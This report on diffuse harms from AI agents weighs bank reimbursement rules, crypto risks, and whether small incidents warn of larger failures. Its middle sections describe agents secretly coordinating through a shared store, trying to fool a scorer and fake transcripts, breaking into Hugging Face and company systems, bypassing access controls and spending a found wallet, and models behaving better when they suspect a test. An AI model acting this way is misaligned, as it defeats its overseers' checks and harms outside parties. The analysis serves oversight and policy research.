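Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist. Investigators could update the list through test purchases faster than sellers could open new accounts. They didn't try this, so the study shows where spammers were vulnerable but not how much spam a blacklist would have prevented.

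Fraud by agents may not depend on so few banks. The spammers' shops usually delivered the goods and hoped for repeat orders, so they needed a long-lasting account for taking card payments. A fraudster who wants a single bank transfer from each victim can borrow or buy other people's accounts and abandon each one within days. Investigators would then have to watch thousands of ordinary accounts instead of a few unusual banks.

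### Britain makes banks repay victims

Since 7 October 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse people whom a fraudster tricked into sending money from one British account to another. The victim's bank must normally repay up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, and the bank that received the money then covers half the cost. Banks can refuse customers who were not careful enough and can deduct up to £100 from each claim, unless the customer's vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves.

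The fraudster may be impossible to find, but the victim knows her own bank, and the bank can pay. If every victim claimed, the penalty would need no multiplier. A survey found that only half of victims seek reimbursement, so before any deduction a £1,000 scam costs the victim's bank and the receiving bank about £250 each on average. Together that is well below the full loss, but receiving banks generally paid nothing before.

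The best evidence on the results is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim sends the money herself. In the first year of the rule, the value of these scams was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks reimbursed 65 percent of the money lost, up from 54 percent.

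The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88 percent, or £316 million over 18 months, because it excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. The £85,000 cap makes little difference, since more than 99 percent of eligible claims fall below it.

It is uncertain how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule applied to all the banks at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. It found that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 percent. This fits the theory, because the worst firms had the most to pay. But firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve in the next anyway. Interviews are more persuasive, since several firms said the prospect of paying had driven their spending on fraud controls. One described a review led by its chief executive,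 followed by new detection models and holds on risky payments.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims are slow to recognise. Frontier Economics acknowledges this for investment scams, and estimates that the annual fall would be £91 million if scams that are slow to be recognised had declined at the same rate as the others.

Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But annual losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused that entire increase, and the slow-to-surface scams fell as assumed, the costs and benefits nearly cancel out, with a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule did more good than harm, because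 fraud would probably have grown without it.

The details are less encouraging for diffuse harm. After the £100 deduction, a person who loses £120 may get back only £20. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to an average of 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value scams. Banks have more reason to stop a £20,000 transfer than a £120 one, and an agent can easily attempt thousands of small ones. Lowering the deduction would help, but banks would then have to process many more small claims.

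The rule also places the whole burden on payment firms. Of these scams, 69 percent by number and 30 percent by value start on online platforms, which owe victims nothing under the rule. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees thought this put the incentive in the wrong place. A duty on banks is useless against harassment, where no money changes hands, so any intermediary duty would have to fall on the email hosts and platforms that carry the messages.

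### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

A duty on banks works only if the money passes through a bank. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that agents with their own cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm because they can pay without going through a bank. A bank can freeze an account or sometimes reverse a payment, but normally no single company can do either on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency payments. The ledger is public but lists addresses instead of names.

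An agent can also publish a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and pays out automatically. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that launches a pyramid scheme after its operator tells it to increase its holdings however it likes. Even if someone shut the agent down, the contract could keep taking people's money, because usually nobody can delete it.

The incidents so far have mostly been accidents. An OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. Because these were not bank transfers, the owners had no bank to contact about the losses.

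Cryptocurrency still involves some intermediaries. People usually buy and sell it through exchanges, which can check identities. Some companies hold customers' digital keys, and issuers of stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency, can often freeze the coins. A pensioner who owns no cryptocurrency has to buy some before an agent can steal it, so both her bank and an exchange have a chance to intervene.

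The British rule leaves this gap open because it excludes payments to crypto exchanges. Frontier Economics estimates that scams through exchanges grew from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although part of that growth probably reflects wider use of cryptocurrency. Extending the duty to exchanges seems the obvious next step, but it would protect newcomers like the pensioner much better than people who already keep cryptocurrency in their own wallets, and some fraudsters would move to exchanges in countries with lax rules.

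Marino and Juels suggest further safeguards, including spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and a way to switch off smart contracts. These would have limited Lobstar Wilde's mistake, but a fraudster who sets up his own agent will leave them out.

### Testing intermediary duties against agents

We can't judge from spam in 2010 or British payment fraud how well intermediary duties work against AI agents. Frontier Economics did not separate frauds that agents carried out from those that people did, and banks usually couldn't tell which were which.

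A government that extends such a duty to crypto exchanges or online platforms could phase it in, starting with a random half of the firms. Comparing the two halves would exaggerate the benefit if fraudsters moved to the firms not yet covered, so researchers would also have to measure total losses. They could ask a random sample of perhaps 20,000 people each year about every payment they regretted, including payments under £100, in cryptocurrency or never reported. Tracing a sample of these cases would give a rough idea of how many involved AI agents, though it would miss most agents running on private computers.

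In a more direct test, researchers would use purpose-built agents to open accounts, send false bills to volunteers and try to collect the money. They would get regulators' consent but would not warn the email hosts, banks or exchanges involved. They would record whether any of these firms stopped each agent, and how much the agent had collected by then.

If firms with the duty stopped many more of the test agents and total losses per person also fell, that would be good evidence that the duty works. If bank losses fell by £50 million while losses through cryptocurrency and foreign accounts rose by the same amount, the duty would only have moved the harm. Researchers should also count the honest payments that firms block, because any bank can reduce fraud by turning away more customers.

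## Are small harms early warnings of larger failures?

Repaying a defrauded pensioner is useful even if AI agents never do anything worse. But some people worry about false bills and fake accounts mainly because they expect something worse to follow. They may think that small and large failures have the same cause, so that counting the small ones shows how likely the large ones are. They may think that small harms will add up to a large one. Or they may hope that small harms will frighten people into preparing. Any of these ideas could be right without the others.

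### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence about causes comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, without any human telling them to. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, the non-profit evaluator METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For that investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

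The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and fetch a "flag", hidden data that proves it succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards on the test. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

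OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they could all install software from the same internal store, called Artifactory. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents' activity there. It asked for help by creating folders with its message as their names. Other agents found the message and replied the same way. They started their replies with "zz", apparently so they would appear first, since their tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

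Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task. But some had read the paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this scorer. Some tried to replace the target with an easier program, and others tried to falsify their transcripts. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments. Recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the others something.

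The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent posted Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for other people's ExploitGym runs, stored on the platform, to try to learn how the scorer worked. The next day they uploaded malicious datasets and got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of those already established on the message board. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and had administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July, when an alert finally led staff to them.

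All of this was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted their calculated answers on the first day and passed.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking up solutions. Either way, they were trying to get a passing mark and had no particular interest in Hugging Face. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and some refused to join. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

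METR openly describes the weaknesses in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the transcript reading. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, although all the fakes METR found were small tests. The agreed scope also left out whether the episode was part of a broader pattern, which someone looking for early warnings would most want to know.

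### Small cheats before the large one

OpenAI has provided some of the missing history. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anybody had found a missing file. Later that month, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, unintentionally erasing the message board. The people in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

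OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had probed for hidden files and grading code more and more often as training went on, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. In this case the small cheats were an early warning of the break-in, and both probably happened because training rewarded a passing mark however the agent got it.

OpenAI's public list of incidents includes similar behaviour elsewhere. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had 19 entries by 16 October. In one incident, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money to complete a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both models met an obstacle, produced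 written reasoning about whether they were allowed to get around it, and concluded that they were. An automated grader then marked some of the first model's responses as correct.

Other developers have had similar trouble. Agents in the AI Security Institute's hacking test also shared accounts and left one another instructions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

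These cases make a shared cause plausible, but they can't show how common it is. Most of the incidents on OpenAI's list happened in May or June, so a few related training runs may have produced many of them. Developers also publish only the cases they find and choose to share. And the same tendency can produce very different amounts of harm. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, its tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold.

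### Fraud that people order

Most recorded diffuse harm, however, comes from agents following harmful instructions, as when a fraudster tells an agent to send false bills and it does. The $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 mostly reflects what criminals want and how cheap their tools are. That figure would barely change even if developers eliminated all unprompted misconduct by agents.

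The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA make the same distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. It calls these companies' systems "super intelligence", the administration's term. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A fraudster's billing agent would not count, nor would the agents in *Agents of Chaos* that leaked emails because a stranger asked. The agent that threatened the nurse probably would count, if its operator had set clear limits.

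Fraud that a person orders an AI to commit still shows whether models refuse criminal instructions. A model that will write ten thousand false bills for a stranger may also help that stranger with something worse. But this is evidence about the danger of people misusing AI, and it reveals very little about what agents do when nobody has asked them to cause harm.

### Heinrich's ratio

The idea that small accidents predict large ones is much older than AI. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers took this to mean that if they reduced the no-injury accidents, major injuries would fall in proportion. A company with 3,300 accidents a year would expect ten major injuries, or five if it halved the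 accidents.

Small harms can warn of larger ones when the severity of an accident depends on luck. The same slip on the same staircase can end in a bruise or a fractured skull, so fewer slips mean fewer fractures. Small harms are a poor warning when minor and major injuries have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with fuel, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. Precautions against everyday injuries, such as holding the handrail, do not prevent a tower from overfilling. A review led by the former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had wrongly treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe.

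The safety engineer Fred Manuele, in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), also objected that nobody can check the ratio. The original records are lost, Heinrich's description of his data changed between editions, and it is unclear how he could have counted accidents that hurt nobody. Manuele has also cited American insurance figures. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of workers' claims under $2,000 fell by 34 percent, while the frequency of claims over $50,000 fell by only 7 percent. If small and large claims had the same causes, their frequencies should have fallen by similar amounts.

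Something like Heinrich's ratio could hold for one type of misconduct by agents. An agent that ignores its limits when it gets stuck will usually find something trivial within reach, such as a visa form, and occasionally something important, such as a company's servers, and which one it finds is largely luck. But there is no reason to expect a fixed ratio between pestering messages and an attack on a power grid. It therefore makes more sense to count incidents by their cause than by the damage they did.

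Even if the ratio of small harms to large failures held today, it might not last. A staircase stays the same height, but AI models keep becoming more capable. A new model might break its limits half as often as the old one but do ten times the damage each time.

### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

A million false bills of $2,000 each would total $2 billion, which is less than 0.01% of what the American economy produces in a year. To cause a catastrophe, small harms would have to damage something that money can't quickly replace.

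The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how this might happen in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a very powerful AI system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many kinds of harm from AI, including manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, continue for years and make one another worse. They gradually weaken the institutions and public trust that societies rely on to recover. The weakened society then fails to survive a shock, such as a large cyberattack, that a healthier one would have withstood.

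Whether damage accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose that each year people repair half of the existing damage and agents then do 10 more units. The damage settles at 20 units, where yearly repairs equal new damage. If people can repair only a tenth of the damage each year, it settles at 100 units. If the damage also slows repair, it may never stop growing.

That last possibility is the worrying one, and the attack on Scott Shambaugh is a small example of how it could happen. Volunteers like him maintain software that many other systems rely on. If harassment by agents drove away enough volunteers, flaws would go unfixed for longer and attackers would have more to exploit. A consumer agency that received a million complaints written by agents would have a similar problem.

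But people usually repair the damage. Telephone, email and banking systems have all faced large numbers of small abuses without collapsing. In Britain, losses from payment scams fell once banks had to repay victims, though some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Kasirzadeh's argument is also hard to test because, until a shock comes, a society that is slowly losing its ability to recover looks much like one that is coping. To test it, researchers would have to measure recovery itself, for example by recording how long maintainers take to fix a reported flaw.

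Another philosopher, Adam Bales, offers a faster version in *A Polycrisis Threat Model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and so do more harm together than they would separately. Rapid progress in AI could cause several crises within a few years, such as mass unemployment, a wave of cyberattacks and a political crisis over both, and governments would have to deal with them all at once. Crises seldom coincide by chance, but these would have a common cause. This model gives little support to the view that false bills are a warning, because each crisis in it is already serious and petty fraud would at most make one of them somewhat worse.

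### Agents that are more capable together

Small agents might also combine into something dangerous. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It suggests that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, rather than as the single system imagined in most safety research. None of these agents would be generally intelligent alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might hire a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run the calculations.

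This is dangerous only if the agents have complementary skills, can find and trust one another, and gain more from working together than they lose to confusion. The danger also depends on nobody watching the group as a whole. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in controlled markets, with checks on identity and reputation and limits on what passes to the outside.

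The July intrusion supports some of this. Agents divided up the work, and METR judges that they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But they also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. They never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for, and they didn't need one. They also weren't a patchwork in the paper's sense, since nearly all were copies of one powerful model. The episode shows that agents can pool their efforts without permission, but it is much weaker evidence that a crowd of ordinary billing and shopping agents would become generally intelligent.

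An older scenario connects petty fraud to catastrophe more directly. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered what would happen if AI agents obtained their own weights (the files that make up a model) and ran themselves outside anyone's control. They would need to earn money, perhaps by scamming businesses over email, then rent or buy computers, run more copies and avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale once agents were capable enough. Each scam would be small, but the proceeds would fund the spread of agents that nobody controls.

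In 2026, METR has focused mainly on misconduct inside AI companies, where agents already have computers to run on and don't need to pay for them. The July intrusion makes the break-ins in the 2024 scenario look easier than they did at the time. But OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying its weights to outside computers or earning money to stay running. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of their activity ended when their runs did.

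### Who prepared, and for what?

OpenAI had a chance to learn from a small failure in May, when its staff saw agents using a message board. OpenAI says this should have led to an earlier response. The company changed its practices only after its agents had broken into someone else's servers. It then paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

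Politicians also reacted quickly to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced another bill, which would make operators and developers liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In November, 26 members of the House founded a caucus on AI safety and cited the breach as a reason (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

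A caucus can't order anyone to do anything, and a bill has no force until it passes. Not every proposal was a response to the intrusion. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a reporting bill introduced on 25 June, before the intrusion.

Incident reporting has progressed the most. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official at the Department of War to design a process. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA followed within days, but it is voluntary. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules that include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

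Existing laws don't cover some small incidents involving AI agents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events such as OpenAI's agents using a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds a similar gap in the EU's reporting rules, which don't cover agents filling an abandoned wiki with posts because this causes no security incident or measurable harm.

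So it took a large and embarrassing failure to make people prepare, after smaller ones had mostly failed to. These preparations do little for the pensioner. They deal with agents that escape control at a handful of developers, but most of her fellow victims lost money to people who fully controlled their agents.

Small failures can even make people less careful. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch, called this the normalisation of deviance. A developer that keeps publishing reports of small incidents could also come to see them as acceptable.

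### Near-miss reports in aviation

Airlines are the usual model for learning from small failures. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight misunderstood an approach to the airport and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks before, and that airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

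The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on early warnings of larger failures. Pilots and others have sent NASA more than two million reports. NASA removes the senders' names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise pilots, does not see who reported. If it learns of a violation by other means, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, provided the act was not deliberate or criminal and did not involve an accident.

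The October guidance adopts part of this. According to Hoefer, it defines a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and it sets up channels for sharing near-miss reports with the government. It can't offer the protection that pilots get. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. California is already suing OpenAI over the July intrusion, so other developers have a reason to write as little as possible.

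Aviation's solution could work here with some changes. A law could protect reports of events that affected nobody outside the company, and leave developers fully liable for events that affected outsiders. The reporting deadline would have to run from when the company should have noticed the event, or the law would reward companies for not looking. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

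Pilots have reason to report their own mistakes because they usually know when they have made one and want to stay alive. An AI agent that breaks a rule files no report, so somebody has to find the violation in its transcript, and agents in the July intrusion were already learning to fake their transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones. Those researchers' work would be more like crash investigation than like the work of NASA's reporting office.

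Near-miss reporting would do less to reduce small, widespread harms, because a firm whose agent nearly sent a false bill has no reason to report it, and a pensioner who nearly paid one may never know it was false.

### Preparing without knowing which claim is right

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan suggest that governments can act before any of this is settled by investing in society's resilience. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want governments to invest in it whether or not superintelligence arrives. They think AI will be transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the defence of the status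 quo.

This advice suits diffuse harm well, because the same defenses are useful whether or not small harms warn of larger failures. A bank that can hold a suspicious payment for a day protects a pensioner whether the sender is a fraudster, a faulty agent or a rogue agent trying to pay for its own servers. Paying maintainers to fix software flaws faster also helps against all three, and makes the slow decline Kasirzadeh describes less likely.

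Resilience works best, though, against harms that arrive repeatedly and leave time to recover, and a society might not recover from the worst catastrophes. It also costs money that governments could spend on preventing such catastrophes. Someone who thinks a sudden catastrophe is likely within a few years would reasonably spend more on controlling the most capable models and less on fraud desks.

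### Measuring unprompted misconduct

The claim about shared causes is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers would need to measure how often agents misbehave without being told to, per unit of activity, across model generations. If small and serious misconduct have the same cause, they should rise and fall together. A better test would be for a developer to train a model to stop cheating on small tasks and see whether serious violations fell by the same proportion. In Manuele's insurance figures, serious cases did not fall in proportion to small ones.

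Existing counts are not nearly good enough. In the AI Security Institute's test, incidents occurred in about 8 percent of runs. Anthropic found three incidents in a scan of 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, and later admitted that it had missed a fourth. The first rate is nearly 4,000 times the second because the tasks, safeguards and definitions of an incident differ.

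Incident counts can mislead without a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published reports on its models: one for Opus 4.6, seven for Opus 4.7 and 13 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have looked harder for incidents or recorded more of them in the later reports, so the rising count doesn't show that incidents became more frequent.

Detecting a change in the rate of rare incidents also takes a lot of data. Suppose the true rate for one model is one in 47,000 transcripts and the rate for the next model is twice that. To have an 80 percent chance of telling the increase apart from luck, researchers would need about 23 incidents from the old model and 45 from the new one, which means more than a million transcripts from each. Vendors have that many. An outside auditor would have to sample them at random and use the same detection method on both models,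 so that better detection was not mistaken for a higher incident rate.

Models that suspect they are being tested are a harder problem. Suppose two models each misbehave once in 1,000 tasks when they think the work is real, and never when they suspect a test. The older one suspects a test in 20 percent of tests and the newer one in 90 percent. Testers would measure 0.8 violations per 1,000 tasks for the older model and 0.1 for the newer one, and report an eightfold improvement, even though the two models would misbehave equally often in real use. Suspicion of tests may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well in the study of Mythos 5.

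Researchers can partly correct for this by reading a model's written reasoning and separating out the tasks where it mentions a test. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. The most reliable rates will therefore have to come from transcripts of ordinary paid work, which are the transcripts customers most want vendors to delete.
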